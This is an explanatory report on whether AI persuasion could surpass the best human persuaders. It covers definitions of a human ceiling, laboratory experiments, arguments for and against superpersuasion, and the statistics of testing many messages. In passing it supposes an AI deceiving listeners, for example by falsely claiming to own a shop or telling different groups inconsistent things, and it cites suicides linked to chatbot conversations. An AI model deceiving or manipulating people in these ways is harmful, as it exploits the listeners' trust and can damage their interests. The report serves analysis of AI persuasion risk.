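# Could AI persuasion exceed any human ceiling? The arguments from optimization and their limits

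## Persuasion, its measurement, and what a human ceiling could mean

Persuasion is the attempt to change what a person believes, wants or does through what one says to them. Orators and philosophers have written about it since antiquity, and over the past century psychologists and political scientists have measured it in experiments. AI became relevant to the subject with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next words and can therefore write essays and hold conversations. Some writers expect these models to become clearly more persuasive than the best humans, an ability called superpersuasion, which need not mean being able to persuade anyone of anything. Sceptics reply that persuasion is limited by the listener, who weighs what they hear and can decline to believe it, however clever the speaker.

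The "human ceiling" is the largest effect that human persuaders achieve, but people use the phrase with very different persuaders in mind. AI systems have already beaten champion debaters in text conversation, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Whether that result exceeds the human ceiling depends on whether champion debaters are the right humans to define it.

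In this report, the persuader is whoever tries to change a mind, the listener is the person whose mind they are trying to change, and the message is everything the persuader says, whether in one text or a whole conversation. An AI might find better messages through reinforcement learning or A/B testing. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In an A/B test, an experimenter randomly assigns people to different messages and compares the results.

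### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion changes how a person sees the options she already has. Bribes and threats change what will happen to her if she agrees or refuses, and force leaves her no option. Suppose a town is considering closing its high street to cars, and one resident is against it. Telling her about another town where shops gained customers after such a closure is persuasion. Offering her £500 to sign a petition for the closure is a bribe, and hinting that her employer might like to hear about her drinking is a threat.

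Some cases are hard to classify. A lie about the other town's shops still counts as persuasion. A bluffed threat uses only words, but it counts as a threat because the resident gives in to a penalty she expects the persuader to impose. The distinction matters because an AI shouldn't be credited with persuasive skill for results that came from something else. If it wins her signature with £500 that somebody gave it, anyone else with £500 could probably have done the same.

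Outside the laboratory, people seldom persuade by words alone. A car dealer offers a test drive, an employer can offer money and status, and refusing a friend can disappoint someone you will see again. An experiment that allows only words excludes these kinds of influence, so a human ceiling measured that way may be too low.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion much more broadly. Linch's "persuasion, broadly construed" covers many kinds of directed social influence, including deception, building relationships, capturing attention, mass campaigns, and even the invention of new ideologies and religions. This definition is closer to what people fear from a very persuasive AI, but such influence is much harder to measure.

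### How an experiment measures it

The usual experiment asks for something narrower. In the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them at random to a text conversation with a persuader, human or AI, or to a control conversation in which a chatbot talked about a neutral topic. In the first study, the persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Afterwards the listeners rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is a difference between averages:

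persuasive effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating after the control conversation

Suppose a thousand residents rate the closure of the high street and are then split at random into two halves, each with an average rating of 40. One half talks to a persuader and then averages 51. The control half chats about gardening and then averages 42. The persuaded half rose by 11 points, but the effect of persuasion is 9, because 2 points of the rise would have happened anyway, perhaps from answering the same question twice. With a random split, stubborn residents can end up concentrated in one half only by chance. Researchers could estimate the effect without the first rating, but adjusting for where each resident started makes the estimate more precise.

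An average effect of 9 points could mean that every resident moved by 9 points, or that one in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move. The groups of human persuaders in these studies had average effects of only about 5 to 10 points, but between 24% and 34% of listeners who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to a human. Those are raw shares, with nothing subtracted for the control conversation. The 100-point scale also limits how large an effect can be, since a resident who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, however good the message.

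Persuasion can affect other outcomes differently from ratings. To measure action, Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control conversation. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. One also cannot simply infer action from attitude. The resident may well come to support the closure and still not sign, and earlier research found that persuasive effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated.

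When the researchers surveyed listeners again five to ten months after the attitude studies, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. We therefore can't infer the ceiling for donations, or for opinions a year later, from the ceiling for ratings taken right after a conversation.

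### Five ceilings

Suppose an AI raises support for closing the high street by 14 points on average in a 15-minute text chat. Has it exceeded the human ceiling?

If the ceiling is the average person, AI has easily exceeded it. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 132 online workers, representative of the British population, who shifted opinions by 4.7 points. But most people have never practised changing a stranger's mind on a policy question, so beating them shows little about what a skilled persuader can achieve.

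The best humans tested in an experiment are a harder standard. To find them, the same researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching, where they could read their old transcripts, see how far each conversation had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The table gives each group's effect on attitudes, with the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) in brackets.

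| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
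| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of live practice | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

Selection and training roughly doubled the effect of an ordinary person, although the estimated gain from coaching was only about 1 point and could be due to chance. Looking at individuals hardly raises the figure either. The researchers estimated the best persuader's effect, that of a coached debater, at 9.9 points after a correction that pulls noisy individual scores towards the group's average. An AI at 14 points is above all of them. However, these persuaders were strangers to their listeners and could only type, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

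That points towards a third candidate, the most persuasive people in history. Linch offers Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai for diplomacy and Bill Clinton for political talk in person, which suggests that the ceiling depends on the kind of persuasion. Nobody measured these people's effects against a control group, and it is hard to separate a persuader's skill from the circumstances. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple owed much to their belief that he could heal their son, and others at court who did not share that belief eventually murdered him. Mass leaders had posters, radio and a party organisation, and often a public that was already looking for someone like them. We have also forgotten similar speakers who lacked such favourable circumstances. So we don't know whether 14 points in a quarter of an hour is more than Clinton could have achieved with the same resident.

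A fourth standard is a human team with data and testing tools. In the high street example, the team might poll the town, write fifty messages, run A/B tests on small samples and send out the winner. No group in the table worked like this, although the coaching gave the debaters a little of it. An AI could be more persuasive than any human debater and still be less persuasive than a well-run campaign office. This comparison probably matters most in practice, because governments, parties and advertisers already have such teams. An AI that only equalled them would make their work cheaper without making anything new possible. The standard needs to specify the tools, because if the team may use language models, its ceiling rises with every new model and it becomes unclear what "AI beats humans" would mean.

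Last comes the listener's limit, the largest effect that any possible message could have on a given listener in a given setting. Write e(m) for the effect of a message m on the resident, M for the set of all messages that could fit into the conversation, and H for the smaller set that human persuaders would ever produce. Then:

human ceiling = the largest e(m) for m in H

listener's limit = the largest e(m) for m in M

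Every message in H is also in M, so the human ceiling cannot be higher than the listener's limit. Anything an AI writes is in M too, so if "ceiling" means the listener's limit, "AI exceeds the ceiling" is false by definition. The interesting quantity is the gap between the human ceiling and the listener's limit. If the best humans tested reach 10 points and an AI reaches 14 in the same setting, then the limit, averaged over listeners, is at least 14, but it could be 15 or 50. Because the comparison gives only a lower bound, beating human debaters, even decisively, does not by itself show that an AI could go far beyond them. The limit also depends on the setting, since a year of daily conversation allows messages that would not fit into fifteen minutes.

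### Ladders and thresholds

Percentage points are not the only way to grade a persuader. One can also ask what the persuader is able to get people to do. A ladder that has come up in discussions of superpersuasion has five levels:

1. Below human. The persuader does worse than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson.
2. Ordinary human. It does about as well as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at the local dealership.
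3. Charismatic leader. It can give people goals they would never otherwise have had, such as devoting their lives to a cause.
4. Hypnotic. Its effects are much stronger than those of the most persuasive humans, though still bounded.
5. Arbitrary control. It can make a person do anything the body is capable of.

The fourth level has two versions. In one, the AI is no better with any single listener than a great leader would be, but it talks to millions of people at once and fits its words to each. This requires only level-three ability and access to a great many people, and others can restrict that access. In the other, the AI gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands. This requires a large gap between the human ceiling and the listener's limit. Human hypnosis is weak evidence for such a gap, since it seems to require a willing and suggestible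 subject and is not known to make people do just anything. The fifth level has little support beyond an argument from principle that some state of the brain precedes every action, so perhaps the right words or sounds could induce that state.

The ladder's lower levels compare the AI with kinds of people, but its upper levels describe what the listener can be made to do. Linch uses a scale that compares AI with people throughout (median human, median professional, peak human, genuinely superhuman) and places current AI between the first two levels. Although AI has beaten professionals in laboratory experiments, Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world so far. The judgement is moderately uncertain, and it concerns the broad family of abilities, so it does not contradict the experiments.

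OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the best-known official threshold for AI persuasion. It covered four categories of catastrophic risk from the company's models: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model's persuasion risk was "low" if its output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article; "medium" if it matched typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person; "high" if it was as effective as a "country-wide change agent"; and "critical" if it could convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

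The medium level resembles the average-person ceiling, and the high level resembles a ceiling set by the great leaders of history. The critical level is a different kind of standard because it specifies how many people must be persuaded and how much they must give up. An AI could add 30 points to support for a car-free high street, three times what the best debaters manage, and still fall far short of the critical level, because most residents would give up very little by agreeing. OpenAI described its estimates of all these thresholds as speculative.

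OpenAI later dropped the category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Those criteria require, among other things, a plausible route to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would keep studying persuasion and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), also thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. None of this is a finding that critical persuasion is impossible. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging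 Face* (2026). Its assessment of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in thezvi's newsletter commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the same three categories but not persuasion.

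## The argument that human skill does not mark the limit

Anyone who claims that an AI could go far beyond the best human persuaders has to show two things: that the gap between the human ceiling and the listener's limit is wide, and that an AI can find messages that lie inside it. Most arguments for superpersuasion rest on some version of these premises:

1. Messages differ in how much they persuade.
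2. Humans have tried only a small part of the possible messages.
3. An AI can write and score far more of them than any human team can.
4. The scores track the effect on real listeners.
5. The messages with the best scores keep working when the AI puts them to use.

If all of this holds, the argument goes, an AI will eventually find messages clearly more persuasive than any that humans have produced.

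Hardly anyone disputes that messages differ in how persuasive they are, and a rough count suggests that humans have tried few of the possible ones. A script of fifty sentences, with ten sensible wordings for each, has 10^50 possible versions. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had tried a billion versions, they would have covered at most 10^20, or one part in 10^30.

An AI can write candidate arguments very easily, but scoring them is harder. When a company trains a model on mathematics, a program can often check an answer almost instantly. To score an argument for closing the high street, someone has to put it to residents and see how they respond, or use a stand-in for them. Each round of testing also tends to bring a smaller gain than the one before.

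Designing an AI to raise a measured score has worked at least once. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI persuasion, describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly aimed for many turns per conversation. In the developers' own study, its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between humans. But people can chat for longer without changing their minds, and a score can rise without any increase in what it is supposed to measure.

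The same paper gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Researchers at Meta trained a program only by having it play against itself, without any human games. It did better than humans at a two-player version but extremely badly among programs trained on human play. It had learned to beat opponents like itself, and people play differently. An AI that practises its arguments only on other AIs could fail with real residents for the same reason. Even a message that does well with real residents in testing can later lose its effect, for instance once they have received similar letters from three campaigns.

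The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%. The premises aren't independent, and most of them can be partly true, so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts about each premise lower the probability of the whole set.

Even if they are all true, they don't imply that any untried message is much better than the best ones people already use. A computer can search every possible game of noughts and crosses, including those nobody has played, and still not beat a careful child, because the child already plays as well as anyone can. If the best human persuaders are also already as good as possible, searching 10^50 scripts won't help. Alexander's bell curve and the argument from combined skills are attempts to show that human persuaders have not reached that limit.

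### The bell curve

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2025) reflects on a scenario he worked on, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. He treats charisma as an ordinary human skill and compares Bill Clinton with the sprinter Usain Bolt. Both are about six standard deviations above average on a bell curve. About one person in a billion is that far out, so a world of 8 billion should contain a handful of such people. On this view, the record depends on population size, and a larger population would have produced someone faster than Bolt.

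Alexander argues that if nothing in the universe could move faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletes would run at exactly that speed and none would stand out. We see no such crowd at the top of running or of charisma, so it would be a strange coincidence if the natural limit lay just where the best human happens to be. The limit on speed is far above human running, since light is at least ten million times faster than Usain Bolt.

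*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, makes a similar point by comparing populations of different sizes. The most gifted person in a village of 100 cannot match the most gifted in a city of a million, who in turn cannot match the most gifted in the world. Villagers would have been wrong to assume that no one could be better than their local champion. Better tools can raise the record further, as steroids did in baseball.

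If the limit on charisma lay two standard deviations above the average, about one person in 44 would be at the limit, and we would probably notice the cluster. But nobody alive reaches seven standard deviations, so a limit there would produce the same curve as a limit at seven hundred. The absence of a cluster therefore makes it unlikely that the limit lies well inside the human range, but it is almost no help in estimating how far above Clinton the limit is.

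If the top persuaders were crowded at a limit, we might not notice. If each persuader has fifty conversations, and listeners' changes of opinion vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone will typically move a persuader's average up or down by almost 3 points (20/√50 ≈ 2.8). So even if all the top persuaders were at exactly the same limit, their measured scores would still spread out into a bell curve.

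The village argument looks weaker when quantified. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. Moving from the village to the city multiplies the population by 10,000 and adds 2.4 standard deviations, while moving from the city to the world multiplies it by another 8,000 and adds only 1.5. The gain in percentage points depends on how much human persuaders vary. If they averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, the best in the world would manage about 11, and with a standard deviation of 3, about 24. Experiments so far suggest that the variation is small. AI Futures Project describes talent as long-tailed, which would allow much more extreme outliers than a bell curve does, but it offers no measurements of persuaders.

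Sprinting is also a misleading comparison, because a runner's speed depends mostly on the runner. A car beats Bolt because it has an engine instead of legs. A persuader's effect depends partly on the listener, who stays the same whoever is talking. Surgery is a closer comparison. Surgical talent may well follow a bell curve with no cluster at the top, but a surgeon can at most save all of her patients, and in routine operations good surgeons nearly do. Similarly, an AI far more skilled than Clinton might get only slightly further with a resident who has made up her mind.

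We also don't know that Clinton is six standard deviations out in skill, because famous persuaders like Rasputin owe part of their success to circumstances. Steve Jobs was known for making people believe whatever he told them, but he also had excellent products and a stage to present them on, and his influence didn't reach far beyond computers and phones. Suppose that success is the sum of skill and circumstances, and that people vary equally in both. Then someone six standard deviations out in success is on average only about 4.2 out in skill, and roughly 90,000 people alive today are at least that skilled, even though they never became president. Even if an AI could copy Clinton's skill, it would still need favorable circumstances of its own to match his success.

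Alexander's conclusion is modest. He says the scenario's writers ended up "weakly predicting" that superpersuasion is possible. He has in mind perhaps one to three further steps along a line that runs from an ordinary person through a very good salesman to Jobs, not a power to hypnotise everyone. His argument also depends heavily on assuming a superintelligent AI that could learn social skills from even fewer encounters than gifted people need. The bell curve is at most a reason to think that persuasive skill could exceed that of the best humans, and gives no reason to think an AI will reach that level.

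### One persuader with everyone's skills

The argument from combination is that an AI with the skills of many persuaders could do better overall than any of them, even if it were no better than Clinton at what Clinton does. Different persuaders succeed with different people, and the AI could use whichever skills suit the listener. Someone who finds Clinton slick may have admired Jobs, or may trust a favourite writer on almost everything. Alexander lists Otto von Bismarck and Taylor Swift among the people whose abilities a superintelligence could combine, and warns readers who feel immune to white teeth and slick hair that it will have something that works on them too.

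Suppose the town has equal numbers of shop owners, parents and pensioners, and three local people argue for closing the high street to cars. The table gives invented effects in points.

| Persuader | Shop owners | Parents | Pensioners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Nurse | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Retired bus driver | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| One persuader with all three skills | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

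The combined persuader doubles the average without doing better with any resident than the right human would have done. In general:

best single persuader = the largest average effect that any one persuader has across all listeners

combined persuader = the average, across listeners, of the largest effect that any persuader has on each

The combined figure can never be smaller than the best single persuader's, and it is larger unless one persuader is at least as good as all the others with every listener. Combination is a better argument than the bell curve because it doesn't rely on talents nobody has seen. It also has a definite limit, which is 12 points in the table. To exceed that, the AI would need messages that none of the three persuaders could have produced.

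The AI can achieve even that result only if it knows which approach suits which resident. It averages 6 points if it chooses at random, no better than the shopkeeper, and 8.4 if it chooses correctly 60% of the time.

The skills also have to work when an AI uses them. The shopkeeper may convince other shop owners because his own business is at stake, and an AI that repeats his words has no business to lose. *Artificial Influence* cites an old finding from the psychology of persuasion that a message's success depends on the communicator's trustworthiness, apparent intentions and affiliations as well as on its content. Bismarck's army and the years Swift's fans have spent with her songs are assets more than skills. Alexander imagines the AI speaking through a video avatar of the most attractive person you have ever seen, which would make it attractive without giving it a business at stake. The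 AI could claim to own a shop, but the claim would fail once somebody asked where the shop was.

Some skills also conflict. Nobody can sound like both a plain-speaking outsider and a seasoned insider in the same conversation. An AI could sound like one to the shop owners and the other to the pensioners, but, like politicians who try this, it would risk the two groups discovering the inconsistency by talking to each other. Combining skills should therefore produce some gain over the best single persuader, but probably less than the table suggests.

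### Whether evolution has already done the search

One objection applies to both arguments. Humans needed allies and partners to have children, and those who could win others over probably got more of both. If so, natural selection has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, and the best humans may already be close to what is possible. Humans should also have become good at resisting persuasion, because people who believed every smooth talker would have lost food and friends. Humans never had to prove theorems to have children, so on this view we should expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion.

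AI Futures Project answers a similar claim about forecasting by arguing that nothing on the African savannah rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no particular reason to think that humans reached them. This argument applies less well to persuasion, which savannah life probably did reward. The same essay's point about intelligence applies better. If humans kept evolving higher intelligence after the invention of agriculture, as some evidence suggests, then they had not reached the maximum before it, and it would be odd if the last 10,000 years had taken them exactly to that maximum.

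Natural selection favours people who persuade slightly better than their rivals, with a brain the body can supply with enough energy, so it need not produce the best possible persuader. Gazelles have evolved to escape cheetahs for millions of years, but a motorcycle can still catch them because their ancestors never had to outrun one. Likewise, our ancestors mostly judged speakers they could see and whose reputations they knew. A text chat with a machine removes many of those cues, which may weaken both resistance and persuasion.

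Still, an AI uses the same words as the human persuaders people have learned to resist, so it is less alien to us than a motorcycle is to a gazelle. I therefore think the objection is real but limited evidence against a very wide gap for ordinary arguments and appeals. It applies less to any form of influence that our ancestors never met.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) turned such doubts into predictions. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think there are few real-world mental tasks at which it could far outperform humans. They argue that in many areas, such as forecasting and persuasion, people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that comes from randomness in the events themselves and that no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that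 AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They attach no probabilities to these predictions, but offer them as a way to tell whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

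Irreducible error is a better reason to expect a ceiling on forecasting than on persuasion. Nobody can perfectly forecast an election that depends partly on chance. Whether a resident signs a petition may also depend on chance, such as how she slept. This limits how well anyone can predict her signature, but not how many signatures a better message could win across the town. A limit on the message's average effect would need a different reason, for instance that residents are good at spotting bad arguments.

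AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible, and even that forecasting may be fairly close to its maximum, but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. By its account, someone looking for the limit of forecasting in the past would have mistaken the best performance known at the time for it. They would have picked professional pundits in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (the small group with the best record in formal tests) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020.

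The prediction about persuasion compares AI with trained people, ideally a team with tools, and concerns only acts against the listener's own interest. To explain why the listener's interest matters, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier evaluation of language models. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. In others, they were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity of their own accord, so such tests don't necessarily show whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

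By that standard, the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide almost no evidence against the prediction. Listeners gave up nothing by changing their view of a policy and at most £1 by donating, and the human experts had no team or testing tools. But the AI's wins do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If human experts had been close to the limit of how far a text chat can change opinions, the AI could not have beaten them so clearly.

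*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, calls the prediction baseless and says that events are already falsifying it. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates, but this experiment again measured only opinions. The reply also points to suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and of a Belgian man who had talked to an AI for weeks. Suicide is gravely against a person's own interest, and these cases are a good reason to worry about chatbots. But nobody knows how much the conversations contributed, or whether a trained human would have had the same effect. Chatbots also have so many users that a few terrible cases could occur even if the average effect were very small.

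For a proper test, researchers would recruit people who stand to lose from what they are asked to support. The owner of the car park behind the high street would lose money if cars were removed, so her signature on a petition to remove them would be stronger evidence of persuasion than a donation of 50 pence. Researchers could compare how often an AI persuades such residents with how often trained canvassers do, given polling data and software. They could not ethically ask for a much greater sacrifice, so the most worrying version of the prediction may never get a controlled test.

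Neither Kapoor nor Narayanan appears to have returned to the prediction since. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which followed the release of GPT-5, they ask why they should bother to state their worldview "if our worldview is almost tautological", and answer that it contrasts with that of people who expect superintelligence. A view that is almost true by definition would survive a failed prediction about persuasion, although the original essay offered its predictions as tests. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they base their case about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can strengthen its defences. That case doesn't depend on a human-level cap on persuasion, so an AI that talked the car park owner into signing would not refute it.

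## How much is gained by testing more messages

An AI can write ten thousand letters about the high street before a human team finishes fifty. The gain in persuasiveness from using the best of the ten thousand instead of the best of the fifty depends mainly on how much the letters' true effects vary.

### The best of n messages

Suppose that an average letter raises support for the closure by 2 points, and that the letters' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The chance that a letter beats the average by more than z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), which is very fast. Among n letters, the best should lie near the level that only about one letter in n exceeds. Setting the expected number of letters above that level to one gives:

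n × e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula slightly overestimates the gain, because the real chance of such a letter is smaller than e^(−z²/2). The table compares the formula's estimates with the exact expected values.

| Letters | √(2 ln n) | Expected lead of the best letter, in standard deviations | Effect of the best letter, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
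| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

The best of the first hundred letters is 2.5 points better than the average letter. Writing another 9,900 adds about 1.3 points, and another 990,000 adds only 1. A letter worth 10 points would be eight standard deviations above the average, and the campaign would have to write about a quadrillion letters to expect one.

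Making the letters more varied helps far more than adding letters. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 1, the best of a hundred letters would be worth 7 points, slightly more than the best of a million in the table.

All of this assumes that effects follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. Some quantities have much more extreme values. Most towns are small, for example, but a few cities are thousands of times larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind, the chance that an effect exceeds x falls as x^(−a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. By the same reasoning as before, the effect of the best of n letters grows as n^(1/a). With a = 3, a search a hundred times larger multiplies the best effect by about 4.6, however large that effect already was.

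If the effects follow a heavy-tailed distribution with a = 3 and the same average of 2 points, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points, hardly more than in the first example. But the best of 100 letters is now worth 8.4 points, the best of 10,000 about 39, and the best of a million about 181, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. The listener's limit must therefore cut off the tail somewhere. Below that cutoff, a huge search could be very rewarding, but the campaign couldn't locate the cutoff from a few dozen ordinary letters.

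### The winner's curse and the price of listeners

So far we have assumed that the campaign knows the true effect of every letter. In practice it only has scores from tests on samples of residents, and some samples happen to contain more people who were about to change their minds anyway. The letter with the best score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so it will tend to do worse in the campaign than in the test, a pattern called the winner's curse. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern at large internet companies, where the winners among thousands of tested features are a mixture of good features and lucky ones.

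For a bell curve, the size of the problem is easy to work out. Write μ for the average true effect, σ for the standard deviation of the true effects, s for the standard error of a score (the typical size of its error), and z for the expected lead in the third column of the table. Then:

r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

expected true effect of the winner = μ + r × z × σ

The gain from searching is proportional to r, the correlation between score and true effect. If s is 1 point, the same as σ, then r is about 0.71. On average, the winner among 10,000 letters will score about 7.4 points but have a true effect of only about 4.7. Half of its apparent lead over the average letter is luck. Testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its effect but doesn't make the letter more persuasive.

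Even a standard error of 1 point is expensive to achieve. If individual residents' answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, a test on k people has a standard error of 25/√k, so each letter needs 625 readers, and ten thousand letters need 6.25 million. All the letters can share one control group, because its error shifts every score equally and does not change the ranking. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses practitioners' figures of $2.50 per test subject and $15,000 to produce one video ad. At $2.50 each, the readers would cost about $15.6 million, even if an AI wrote the letters for free.

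With a fixed number of readers, testing more letters eventually makes the result worse. The table shows what happens if the campaign divides 62,500 people equally among its letters.

| Letters | Readers per letter | Correlation r | True effect of the winner, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,250 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 625 | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | about 62 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
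| 10,000 | about 6 | 0.10 | 2.4 |

With 10,000 letters, the scores are so noisy that the top-scoring letter is barely better than one picked at random. An AI that could write unlimited letters would gain nothing here from writing more than about a hundred.

A campaign can lower the price by adjusting for people's initial opinions. If this halves the variation in their answers, the campaign needs only a quarter as many readers. An organisation with its own large audience may not have to pay readers at all. An average A/B test on Microsoft's search engine Bing involves about 20 million users, three times as many as the 10,000 letters require. But a search engine records what its users click on, and seldom whether they have changed their minds about a high street. A model that predicts readers' reactions would avoid the cost altogether, if its predictions were good enough.

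### What real testing has found

The largest body of evidence on political messages comes from tests run for election campaigns. Hewitt and colleagues analysed every qualifying experiment that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. These 146 experiments tested 617 video ads on over 500,000 respondents. Swayable randomly assigned people to one of a campaign's ads or to a public service video on a subject such as texting while driving, then asked questions including how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes tests that failed, so it avoids the usual problem that people publish only the ones that worked.

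The researchers separated real differences between ads from noise in the scores. The last two columns of the table extend the researchers' estimates using the bell-curve formula, assuming perfectly accurate scores.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects | Best of 100 ads | Best of 10,000 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.27 | 1.42 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
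| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

In the presidential race, even the best of 10,000 ads would have moved vote choice by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This estimate is based on effects measured right after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field. It also depends on how much the ads' effects varied, and the ads were made by professionals who probably had similar ideas about what an ad should look like. A writer with stranger ideas might produce ads whose effects vary more, in which case 2 points would be too low.

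Testing can still be very worthwhile for a campaign, since a good ad is commonly about 50% more effective than an average one. In the researchers' simulation of a Senate race, a campaign with $5 million would win about 25,000 votes by spending everything on airtime, and about 15,000 more if it first spent the optimal share on tests. That share was roughly 10 to 13% for budgets between $500,000 and $5 million. The simulation assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the real election, which nobody has tested, as far as the researchers know. If the assumption holds, a rich campaign can gain thousands of votes by testing messages, even if no single message is remarkable.

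Messages that ask for an action show a similar spread. A megastudy is a large field experiment that tests many ideas at once on the same population, with the same measure of success. In the autumn of 2020, the behavioural scientist Katherine Milkman and her colleagues ran one of the first with the pharmacies of the American retailer Walmart. According to *A guide to megastudies*, the organisers invited proposals from roughly a hundred behavioural scientists. The chosen teams wrote 22 text messages or sets of messages encouraging people to get a flu shot. Nearly 700,000 patients received one of them or none, and the researchers recorded who got vaccinated over the next three months.

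Every message raised the vaccination rate by between 1 and 3 percentage points compared with no message. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that the most effective approaches involved telling patients that a flu shot was "waiting" for them and sending more than one reminder. With about 30,000 people per message, the standard error of each vaccination rate was at most 0.3 points, so chance cannot explain the whole range, though the winner's curse probably exaggerated it somewhat. The best of the 22 messages by selected experts was thus perhaps a point better than a typical one. Another megastudy, on Covid boosters in November 2022, tested adding free rides to reminders. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports that the rides brought no further gain. Some of the people who were easy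 to persuade may already have responded to the reminder.

### The heavy tail at Bing

Tests of changes to web pages have produced very different results. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) covers about 1,500 tests of changes to Bing, such as new ways of ranking or displaying results. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes did almost nothing, and the measured effects had a standard deviation of only 0.063%. But the best change had a measured effect of 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations. If the effects followed a bell curve, the largest of 1,500 should be between three and four standard deviations.

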